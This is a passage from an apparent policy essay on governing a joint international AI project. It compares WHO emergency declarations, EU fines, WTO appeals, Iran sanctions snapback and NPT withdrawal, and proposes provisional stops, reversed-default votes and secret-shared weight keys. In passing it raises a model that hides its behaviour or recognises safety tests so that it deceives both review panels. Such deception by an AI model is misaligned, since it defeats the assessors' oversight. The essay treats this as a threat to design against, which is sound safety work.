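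WHO's Director-General first forms a preliminary view on whether there is an emergency, relying mainly on information from the affected government, and then has to consult that government. If they agree that there is one, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that if they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether there is an emergency. Until 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency.

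Under Article 48 the Director-General chooses the committee's members, at least one of whom should be an expert nominated by the affected state. Article 49 lets that state present its views but not postpone the meeting to do so. The committee advises, but the Director-General makes the final decision. Under these rules an unwilling government can delay an emergency declaration by little more than two days, though in practice it can delay one much longer by withholding information.

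A declaration creates few legal duties. WHO's recommendations aren't binding, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. But according to Völkerrechtsblog, governments often cited the declaration in emergency decrees during the COVID-19 pandemic, and courts considered it when they ruled on restrictions.

Article 12 also requires the Director-General to consider the scientific evidence, the committee's advice and the risk of interference with international traffic. The law therefore allows for some consideration of trade and travel, but not of whether the affected government would take offence or whether a declaration would do any good. These last two concerns have still come into the discussions, partly because a declaration combines a finding (that the outbreak is extraordinary and may spread) with a decision to alarm the world. An expert may accept the finding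 but advise against raising the alarm, and the public then hears only that there is no international emergency.

### Seven outbreaks

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour, 25 April 2009 | Same day |
| Ebola, West Africa | In favour at its first meeting, 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
| Ebola, Congo | Against three times from October 2018; in favour on 17 July 2019 | Same day |
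| COVID-19 | Divided, 22–23 January 2020; in favour on 30 January | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox | Against in June 2022; against again on 21 July, by nine to six | 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, new upsurge | In favour, 14 August 2024 | Same day |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | In favour, 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026, before the committee met |

In 2009, WHO declared the H1N1 influenza outbreak an emergency and also ranked it on a six-level pandemic scale, which measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. In May, Britain, Japan and other governments urged WHO to consider severity before moving to the top level. Director-General Margaret Chan moved to that level on 11 June, which activated several governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The disease turned out to be mild for most people.

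Critics then asked whether drug companies had influenced WHO. The medical journal BMJ reported in 2010 that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. WHO had named only the chair of the emergency committee, to shield the other members from outside influence, so outsiders could not check those members' interests. A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and the weak rules on conflicts of interest. WHO now publishes the members' names.

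Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but Chan didn't convene a committee until August. By then nearly 1,000 people had died and the virus was spreading rapidly in three countries. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO messages from June 2014. One senior official had called an emergency declaration a last resort, and a memo to Chan warned that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act. WHO delayed partly because it feared angering those governments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congo ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency* (2019).

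The messages show that WHO officials worried about how governments would react, but not that any government had told WHO to wait. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable and WHO's leadership too timid. Some commentators think criticism over H1N1 had made WHO afraid of another false alarm, which is plausible but is an inference.

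Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, defended the delay by saying that an earlier declaration would have been no magic bullet, because countries had responded to the August declaration more with travel restrictions than with help. He was right about the restrictions, but governments that had not been warned could not send help. An official who softens a warning because people may misuse it is also making a decision that belongs to others.

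The committee met about a new Ebola outbreak in Congo in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an international emergency. By the June meeting, the virus had reached Uganda and killed a five-year-old boy and his grandmother. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but not for the world, UN News reported. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said a declaration would bring little benefit and might do great harm, because other countries might restrict travel and trade in response.

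These are reasonable points about the consequences of declaring an emergency, but they do not answer the legal question of whether the outbreak met the criteria. On 17 July, after a case in the city of Goma and more than 1,600 deaths, the committee changed its advice and WHO declared an emergency. The legal scholar Alexandra Phelan told The Christian Science Monitor that the declaration was long overdue, but also warned that governments might stop reporting outbreaks if they came to see declarations as punishment.

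On 23 January 2020 the committee was almost evenly split on whether COVID-19 was an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, did not declare one. Over the next week the number of confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January, and WHO declared the emergency two days later.

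An inquiry requested by WHO's members and led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press show WHO officials complaining privately that month about how little China was telling them, while WHO praised China in public. Evidence that China got the declaration postponed is much weaker. The magazine Der Spiegel, citing German intelligence, reported that Xi had phoned Tedros on 21 January and asked him to delay a warning. WHO said that no such call took place, and a divided committee with poor data would be enough to explain the delay.

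In July 2022 nine members of the committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. The opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and mostly confined to men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so against the committee's majority view. He overrode the committee in favour of caution, and did so openly, since WHO published the arguments of both sides.

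In January 2020 Tedros still needed governments' votes for a second term. By July 2022 he had been re-elected and could not run again. This fits the earlier argument that officials act more freely once they can no longer seek reappointment. But two cases are far too few to test it, and no single government had as much to lose from the mpox decision as China had in 2020.

### Vague criteria

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) examined 66 emergency committee statements about nine outbreaks and recorded which of the legal criteria each one used to justify its advice. They found that the committees had interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and had often failed to say which ones an outbreak met. The committees meet in private, so the published statements may understate the quality of their discussions, but governments and the public could see only the statements.

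Vague reasons help anyone who wants to influence a verdict. If a committee never says whether a disease has met the "extraordinary" criterion, nobody can show that it applied a different standard to a powerful country. Specific reasons make a sudden change of standard easier to see.

Assessors in a joint AI project could avoid the problem by separating their findings from their advice. They would first report whether the model had met each agreed criterion for danger, within hours and without considering who might be upset. They would then advise, in a second document, on whether to tell the public and how to avoid a panic among the members. A government could still argue against raising the alarm, but it would find it harder to keep the danger out of the record.

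### A level above the old alarm

On 30 January 2020 WHO issued its highest alert, but many governments did little for weeks. More of them acted after 11 March, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, although that word had no legal meaning in the Regulations. On 1 June 2024 WHO's members adopted amendments that added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. Think Global Health (2024) traces the new level to the slow response to COVID-19. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, but they don't bind the United States, which rejected them.

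The Council of the European Union's text of the *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines a pandemic emergency as an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also be overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing both. Finally, it must require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

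This reform does not help an official who hesitates to give the first warning, because it adds a level above the old one. Several reviewers had asked for a lower level instead. Stocking's panel proposed an intermediate alarm in 2015, and another review committee did so a year later. The emergency committee that could not agree on COVID-19 also complained that its only options were to declare an emergency or not, and suggested something in between. The United States proposed an intermediate alert in 2022, but the final amendments left it out.

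### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda without waiting for a committee. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, but eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many more people were infected. Two travellers from Congo with no apparent link had fallen ill in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gave the evidence for each legal criterion, as critics of the earlier committees had wanted.

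The statement also mistakenly listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, which a second test showed to be negative. WHO corrected the text and published a note giving the old and new wording. The conclusion didn't depend on that case. An urgent verdict on an AI model will probably contain similar mistakes, and an announced correction gives opponents less to exploit than an unannounced one that somebody else discovers.

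The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros that this was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. By the next day there were almost 600 suspected cases, compared with 246 on 16 May. Declaring the emergency before the committee met had saved about two days. However, the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, as Tedros acknowledged in a briefing (WHO (2026)). Völkerrechtsblog links the late detection partly to American aid cuts, which had put thousands of community health workers out of work.

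The affected governments had cooperated, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness about the risk. The episode therefore shows that one official can act quickly, but it doesn't show whether that official could withstand an angry government.

WHO advised every country to keep its borders open. Within days the United States banned entry to travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) listed only the first two as having detected the virus. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days. Congo and Uganda had reported honestly and faced these restrictions as a result. The Regulations allow stricter measures only if a government can justify them on health grounds, and Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with that rule.

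The early declaration did not contain the epidemic in Congo. Uganda detected no new cases after 16 July, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) called the continuing growth in Congo of "grave concern". By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Fighting in the region and the lack of a vaccine make it difficult to say what the declaration achieved. In August, WHO again decided that the outbreak did not qualify as a pandemic emergency, which shows how high the threshold for this new alert level is.

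### What a smaller alarm would change

When WHO had only one alarm, a country could lose trade, tourism and goodwill if WHO sounded it, even if the danger turned out to be small. If a joint AI project also had a single alarm, such as shutting down all its models, its assessors would hesitate to use it on weak evidence, and governments would press them hard not to use it.

Suppose a full alarm causes a loss of 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. It is worth sounding only if the probability of danger is above 30 per cent. A smaller alarm might restrict the model's network access while the assessors read its logs. If it causes a loss of 2 and prevents 40 of the 100, it is worth sounding at any probability above 5 per cent, so the first warning can come much earlier.

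The smaller alarm can also delay the full one. Once the smaller alarm is available, the full alarm is worth its extra cost of 28 only if the probability of the remaining loss of 60 is above 28/60, or about 47 per cent. With these invented numbers, the delay is sensible. But a government that opposed the full alarm could always recommend the smaller one as a compromise, and assessors under pressure might accept it for too long. To guard against this, the project could define in advance the evidence that requires each level and set a date by which the assessors must either upgrade a smaller alarm to a full one or withdraw it.

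The levels have to measure danger. The 2009 influenza scale tracked how far the virus had spread, which was easy to observe, but did not measure severity, which mattered more to governments buying vaccine. An AI scale based only on capability would have a similar fault, because a very capable model under reliable control may be less dangerous than a weaker one that hides its behaviour. Fineberg's committee also found the influenza scale needlessly complex. Three levels would probably be enough for a joint project: closer monitoring, disconnection of one model, and a halt to all related models.

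Alarms can also differ by recipient. In May 2026 WHO rated the risk as very high in Congo, high in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and low elsewhere. It issued one set of recommendations for Congo and Uganda, another for the countries bordering them and a third for all others. Assessors could likewise give a model separate ratings for a sealed laboratory, the research computers and public release. They would then have less reason to soften a warning about one use for fear of ending the others.

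### A stop that expires

The model in the opening example is still disconnected, and it stays off while its safety is uncertain. An emergency alarm matters more for a model that is already running. The project could let its chief assessor order a *provisional stop*. The stop would take effect at once and expire after, say, two weeks unless the rest of the assessment panel confirmed it. Tedros also acted first in 2026 and got the experts' view two days later, though his declaration would not have lapsed if they had disagreed.

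The time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken stop. If a rival is four months behind, a two-week stop uses up about an eighth of the project's lead. Governments could probably tolerate one or two mistaken stops a year, but four would use up almost half the lead. An official who ordered a third stop after two false alarms would come under heavy pressure to wait for more evidence. Chan may have felt similar pressure after H1N1.

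An expiry date also gives governments a reason to delay. If the council had to confirm a provisional stop, a government could end it by refusing, as under the thirty-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Having the other assessors confirm it instead would prevent this, but governments might still withhold the logs until the two weeks had passed. The treaty could pause the two-week period whenever the assessors had asked for evidence and not received it. It should also forbid a second provisional stop based on the same evidence, because otherwise one stubborn official could keep a safe model off indefinitely.

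One official can act faster than a committee, but then a government has to frighten or persuade only one person. In 2014 only Chan could convene the Ebola committee, and while she waited, the experts had no formal way to give advice. In 2015 an expert panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine proposed making a standing committee, protected from political interference, responsible for declaring emergencies. Such a committee would be harder to pressure, though the split over COVID-19 suggests it might also be slower.

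A joint project could still act quickly if it let any one of several officials order a provisional stop. If pressure silences each of three officials half the time, and they decide independently, all three stay silent only one time in eight. But if each has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a mistaken stop in a given month, the chance of at least one mistake that month is about 14 per cent. That risk is acceptable only if stops are short and do not single out whoever reported the problem. Congo and Uganda lost access to other countries after reporting Ebola. A stop should apply to every copy of the model, including the host's, so that a member that reports a near-miss is not the only one to lose the use of its model.

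## How many votes it takes to set a finding aside

An emergency stop gains time, but even after the assessors confirm it, the member states may be able to vote to switch the model back on. How hard that is depends on the size of the majority they need and on the default rule, which determines what happens if no proposal gets enough votes.

Suppose a council of six governments needs four votes to act. If a negative verdict takes effect only when the council approves it, any three governments can defeat it by withholding their votes. If the verdict stands unless the council rejects it (a *reversed default*), any three can protect it by withholding theirs.

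| Votes the council needs to act | Governments needed to defeat a verdict that requires approval | Governments needed to defeat a verdict that stands unless rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 6 |

A higher threshold therefore protects a verdict only if the verdict stands by default. In the opening example, four of the six governments had reasons to proceed. If five votes were needed, those four could block a verdict that required approval but could not overturn one that stood by default.

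### Fines for budget deficits

To enforce its limit on budget deficits, the European Union has tried both requiring a majority to adopt a finding and requiring one to block it. Its members agreed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and the European Commission checks whether they do. By 2003 France, Germany and Italy were all above the limit. The Commission recommended that the Council, in which national ministers vote, find that France and Germany had not done enough and give them formal notice to reduce their deficits. On 25 November 2003 the recommendations did not get the majority they needed, and the Council adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold.

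The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice (2004) annulled the conclusions. The Council had suspended the procedures on grounds that its own rules did not allow, and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the judges would not hear the complaint about the failed vote, because they held that when a proposal doesn't get a majority, there is no decision to annul. The ministers could therefore have lawfully left both procedures stalled by failing to agree and adopting nothing. A duty to give reasons would not have helped, because it would apply only to decisions the Council adopted.

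After the euro debt crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) reversed the default for fines. Once the Council finds that a euro country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of the country's GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Before the reform was adopted, an article on VoxEU argued that it would strengthen enforcement because a qualified majority is always hard to assemble, so the default is the most likely outcome.

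The Council of the European Union found on 12 July 2016 that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits. Portugal's standard fine was about €359 million, but the regulation lets the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if economic circumstances are exceptional or the country submits a reasoned request. According to *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), Portugal's circumstances were not exceptional, and the fine was small enough to be compatible with correcting the deficit. The Council cancelled it anyway, citing Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its promises of further measures, and Spain paid no fine either.

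*The second death of the Stability Pact* (Gros, 2016) compares the two episodes. In 2003 the Commission held to its recommendation and the ministers defeated it. In 2016 the Commission proposed to cancel the fines, after Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had reportedly lobbied several commissioners. Business Recorder reported that officials in Berlin did not dispute that he had telephoned the commissioners about Spain, whose caretaker government belonged to his political camp. He would have needed a qualified majority of ministers to stop the fine in the Council.

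Sacher (2021) gives a different explanation in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*. After interviewing 22 Commission and national officials, he concluded that the dominant figures in the Commission thought fines inappropriate for countries that were cooperating and recovering from a crisis. He accepts that other explanations may also hold. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, pointed to a broad European consensus for cancelling the fines and thought it wise not to provoke "unnecessary divisions". So governments' views probably influenced the Commission, whether or not they contacted it directly.

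Sacher also studied two earlier cases. In 2013 the Commission's figures clearly showed that Belgium had missed its target, and the Council agreed. The Commission then made no recommendation about a fine, mainly because its lawyers doubted that a rule in force only since December 2011 could apply to earlier years. France's figures in 2015 were less clear. By one method France had done what the Council asked, and by another it was 0.2 per cent of GDP short. The Commission wrote that the information did not allow it to conclude that France had failed, and proposed two more years to correct the deficit.

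The Commission made the finding but avoided the penalty when the figures were clear, and avoided the finding itself when they were ambiguous. The evidence for an alignment verdict will usually be ambiguous, so reluctance to stop a model is likely to affect the verdict itself.

### Trade rulings

Trade law made rulings harder to set aside much earlier, in 1995. Until then, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute became binding only if every government in the system accepted it, so the losing government could block it alone. The World Trade Organization (WTO) now adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, opposes it.

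The governments that gave up this veto wanted protection against bad rulings, so they also created an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom would hear each appeal. But any member could still block the appointment of a judge. The United States had long complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a new appeal.

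The WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the EU had brought over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States had in effect given losing governments their veto back without changing the rule on adopting rulings. The EU and some other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the arrangement binds only the governments that join it.

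### The return of sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used a reversed default when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in Resolution 2231. If a party to the deal notified the Council that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments, the UN sanctions suspended under the deal would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia or China can normally use a veto to protect a partner from sanctions, but this mechanism, known as *snapback*, let the United States, Britain or France use one to restore them.

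After Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025, a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran suspended received only four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Opponents of the extension had enough votes to defeat it without a veto, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September.

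Russia and China consider the snapback notice invalid. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the two countries argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it.

Russia and China then opposed the bodies that were supposed to monitor the sanctions. In March 2026 they tried to stop the Council from discussing its Iran sanctions committee and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, Dawn reported. But diplomats said the two governments had rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed in April for the committee's panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). By September the committee still had no chair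 and could not work. On 17 September, 11 members supported extending the panel's mandate by one year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

The veto is consistent with their legal position, since an expert panel would have nothing to monitor if the sanctions had ended. Britain replied that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member. But the Council has lost its main independent source of evidence about who is breaking the sanctions.

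### Where the pressure went

If governments can no longer win a vote against a finding, they might turn to an earlier step or to one with weaker protection.

| Case | Step with the reversed default | Step that failed | Why that step was weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines | The Council's vote on the fine | The Commission's recommendation | The Commission could recommend a fine of zero |
| WTO rulings | Adoption of the ruling | Appointment of appeal judges | Any member could block an appointment |
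| Iran sanctions | Return of the sanctions | Renewal of the expert panel | Any permanent member could veto renewal |

The failure came before the protected step in the EU and WTO cases and after it in the Iran case. In all three, it came at a step with weaker protection. This fits the second half of the prediction better than the first, though it doesn't prove that the reversed default caused the shift.

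The evidence is weakest for the EU, because the Commission may have been lenient out of conviction. In the WTO, the United States openly used its power over appointments, but only after two decades in which members routinely adopted rulings, and it objected to how the judges read the law in general rather than to one verdict. The Iran dispute moved from one step to the next within a year. But Russia had also vetoed the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, even though the sanctions on North Korea had no snapback, so Russia might have opposed an Iran panel under any voting rule.

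A reversed default can still be useful. For the governments that accept the snapback, the sanctions on Iran are in force despite opposition from Russia and China. But a joint AI project should protect every step a verdict depends on in the same way, including the appointment of assessors and the renewal of their mandate. The verdict should also stop the model automatically. If an official first had to recommend a stop, as the Commission has to recommend a fine, governments would lobby that official.

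### Counting votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

When votes are weighted, it can be hard to see how well a threshold protects a verdict. Suppose that the US-led project Forethought proposes also had independent assessors, and that their verdict stood unless the members overrode it. Under the plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would be for all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies and individuals would get none.

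If an override were an ordinary decision, the United States could override any verdict alone. If it were a major decision, it would need two thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the plan, the support of six of the nine founders.

Whether the United States has two thirds of the votes depends on which shares carry votes. The plan doesn't make clear whether the 10 per cent of shares for countries in good standing would carry votes. In the table, one point is 1 per cent of all shares.

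| Shares that carry votes | Voting points | US share of votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All but the reserved 10 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All but the 23 points for sale, if companies buy them | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only those of the founders | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

If all 100 points carry votes, the United States can only just reach two thirds with the support of all eight other founders. If one of them refused, the United States and the other seven would have 65.1 per cent, assuming the eight hold equal shares, and would need support from other shareholders. If companies buy all 23 points, those points carry no votes and the United States reaches two thirds alone.

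If other governments bought more than one of the 23 points for sale, the total would rise above 78 voting points and the United States' 52 would fall below two thirds. It would then again need a partner to set a finding aside. A seemingly financial decision about who may buy shares could therefore determine whether a safety verdict stands. The treaty could avoid this by requiring two thirds of all 100 points, including those that carry no vote.

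The founders' condition gives more reliable protection because share sales don't affect it. The United States would always need five other founders to set a verdict aside, so any four of the others could uphold it, even though four equal shareholders would have only 7.5 points between them. The draft treaty as written would not provide this protection.

### Votes from the states that gain least

Forethought's thresholds are based on shares and founders, not on who benefits. Under the formula in the opening section, a member that would gain little and could lose a lot accepts less risk, so its consent to an override is better evidence that the risk is worth taking.

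Ownership shares give a rough idea of how much the members' risk limits would differ. The United States has about 340 million people and would own 52 per cent of the project. The eight other founders have about 420 million and would own 15 per cent. If gains were proportional to shares and a catastrophe harmed everyone equally, the American gain per person would be about four times that of the other founders. A risk limit of 4 per cent for the United States would then correspond to about 1 per cent for the other founders. For the rest of the world, with its reserved 10 per cent, the limit would be below 0.04 per cent. This calculation leaves out military advantage, which would probably widen the gap, and new medicines, which might narrow it.

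The treaty could require an override to win a second majority among the members with the least to gain from it. To prevent arguments after a verdict, the treaty would have to identify those members beforehand by measurable benefits, such as large shareholdings, planned military use or contracts for national companies.

In the opening example, the treaty would class the first two governments as main beneficiaries because of their defence and industrial plans for the model. Suppose an override needs votes from four of the six governments, including more than half of the four that are not main beneficiaries. The government that fears a rival and the one that needs help in a trade dispute would join the first two in voting for the override. It would then have four of the six votes, but only two from the four other governments, so it would fail.

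The first government could still win by offering a trade concession to one more member. A state that cares little about the model may accept a small one. A secret ballot would make such deals harder, because the first government couldn't check how the other member voted, but citizens would not know whether their own government had accepted the risk. A recorded vote seems better because a government that had traded its vote would at least have to defend that vote at home.

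### Correcting a mistaken verdict

Requiring two thirds of the votes to override a verdict protects a mistaken verdict as much as a correct one. Under Forethought's shares, the members other than the United States have 48 per cent of the votes in total, so they could never override a verdict without its support. If the United States wanted to keep a safe model switched off, perhaps because an ally would benefit most from the model, a reversed default would help it do so.

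The Iran sanctions are similarly hard to lift now. Even if Iran satisfied the inspectors, the governments that consider the sanctions in force would expect ending them to require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. WTO members can in principle correct a reading of trade law by a three-quarters vote, but they have preferred to decide by consensus. The lack of a practical way to correct the judges may have contributed to the American decision to disable the Appellate Body.

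Mistakes could be common even if the assessors were good. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that the assessors stop nine of these but also stop a fifth of the 90 safe ones. They would deliver 27 negative verdicts, 18 of them wrong. If governments saw that most of the stopped models turned out to be safe, they would soon want an easier override.

A second technical review could correct many of these mistakes without letting governments vote on the facts. If another panel were just as accurate and made its errors independently of the first, it would clear about 14 of the 18 safe models. It would also clear, on average, 0.9 of the nine dangerous ones, raising the number of dangerous models that get past the assessors from 1 to 1.9 in every 100 tested.

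About 6 per cent of the models that the second panel cleared would be dangerous. That is above the limit of 3.9 per cent for State B, the bolder of the two states in the earlier example, so a model should not be switched back on automatically just because the panels disagree. The treaty could instead lower the threshold for an override, say from five of six votes to four. If both panels found against a model, the chance that it was dangerous would be about 69 per cent, and an override would still need five votes.

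These figures hold only if the panels' errors are independent. If both panels used the same tests, a model that recognised those tests could deceive both. The second panel should have different staff and design its own tests, though it would need the first panel's records to find a mistake in them. The developers could also ask the second panel to judge a narrower use, such as a connection to fewer computers, as lecanemab's maker won a positive opinion for a narrower group of patients.

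The first verdict must stay in force during the review. An appeal at the WTO suspends the ruling, so the losing side benefits from blocking the appointment of appeal judges. If the model stayed off until a second panel cleared it, a government that wanted the model would have a reason to let that panel work. A government that wanted the model to stay off might still try to block appointments, so the members should appoint the reviewers before testing begins and give them a fixed deadline, perhaps thirty days. Any further review should require new evidence, as re-examination by the first panel does.

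## Withdrawal, seizure and physical locks

A government that can't win a vote to set a verdict aside may leave the project, as most treaties allow. Or it may stay and send soldiers to take control of the computers in data centres on its territory, which a voting rule can't prevent.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe the events and give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, as ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains.

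North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, citing a military exercise and the alleged bias of international inspectors. It retracted the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it claimed that it had already used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993. PBS (2003) reported that it also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

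According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, the general view was that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April, three months after North Korea announced it. But the three governments that keep the treaty's official records issued no ruling. China and Russia objected to the Security Council taking up the matter, and China delayed a statement criticising North Korea.

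The date of withdrawal mattered legally because North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership of the NPT, but it made little practical difference. North Korea removed the inspectors' seals and cameras and expelled three inspectors in December 2002, and it restarted its reactor in February 2003, according to Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*. On the general view, it was then still bound to admit inspectors. It kept the reactor, the fuel and the scientists, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

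A treaty for a joint AI project could at least prevent the argument about dates by stating that a retracted withdrawal notice lapses completely. It would also have to deal with a government that ignores the notice period.

### The United States and the World Health Organization

WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it had paid its dues for the current financial year. WHO accepted this condition, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

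The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2025 and declared the withdrawal complete exactly a year later, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the State Department had said it would not pay the outstanding dues before leaving. In May 2026 a committee of WHO's members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid. Only a member can have its voting rights suspended, and Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that WHO still regarded the United States as a member.

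Argentina had not reserved a right to leave WHO. According to Think Global Health, WHO's Director-General advised members not to accept Argentina's withdrawal notice as effective. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that members instead adopted a compromise that only took note of it. When seven Soviet-bloc states walked out in 1949 and 1950, WHO called them "inactive members" and later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues. WHO could refuse to recognise these departures, but it couldn't make the states take part.

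After leaving WHO, the United States kept its laboratories and disease experts, and some of the benefits of membership. Its health department, HHS, said in January 2026 that the country had ended its official participation in WHO's technical groups. A month later, American government scientists attended WHO's flu vaccine meeting by video, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). Their agency, the CDC, is one of seven major laboratories that analyse flu samples for WHO's network, so the other members also had reason to keep it involved. A joint AI project would similarly struggle to exclude a departing member whose chips or researchers it still needed.

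### What a host would take

The state hosting a joint AI project would keep the buildings, the power supply, the chips and most of the staff. It might also keep the model's weights (its stored numbers). A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under half an hour.

The host could seize the data centres without leaving the treaty. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of them once the project Forethought proposes had created AGI. The project would own the models, but legal ownership would give it little protection if the host's police controlled the site.

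Several researchers have therefore proposed physical locks. *Taking control* (2023) proposed one version, a multinational consortium with a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. Forethought's locks are also meant to restrain the consortium's own members.

### A key divided among nine governments

Forethought would encrypt the weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each founder would hold part of the key, the secret number that decrypts the weights, rather than part of the weights themselves.

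To let any six of nine members recover a key *k*, the project chooses five random numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₅, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵. Member 1 receives *f*(1), member 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Any six of these points determine the curve, and therefore *k*, but five do not.

Here is a small example with a key of 7. All the arithmetic uses a circle of 11 numbers, on which 11 counts as 0 and 12 as 1. If the five random numbers are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, the nine members receive 0, 10, 3, 5, 9, 3, 9, 1 and 10. The first six members can then calculate

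*k* = 6*f*(1) − 15*f*(2) + 20*f*(3) − 15*f*(4) + 6*f*(5) − *f*(6) = 0 − 150 + 60 − 75 + 54 − 3 = −114.

Adding 11 to −114 eleven times gives 7, the key. If member 6 refuses to help, the other five know only that *k* = −111 − *f*(6). Each of the eleven possible values of *f*(6) gives a different key, so the five have learned nothing about the key. A real key can have 78 digits, far too many to guess.

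This part of the technology exists and is secure. The body that manages the internet's address system protects a backup of its master key in a similar way, and restoring it takes five of seven keyholders. In Forethought's project, any four founders could keep stored weights locked, even if the United States had enough shares to win a vote.

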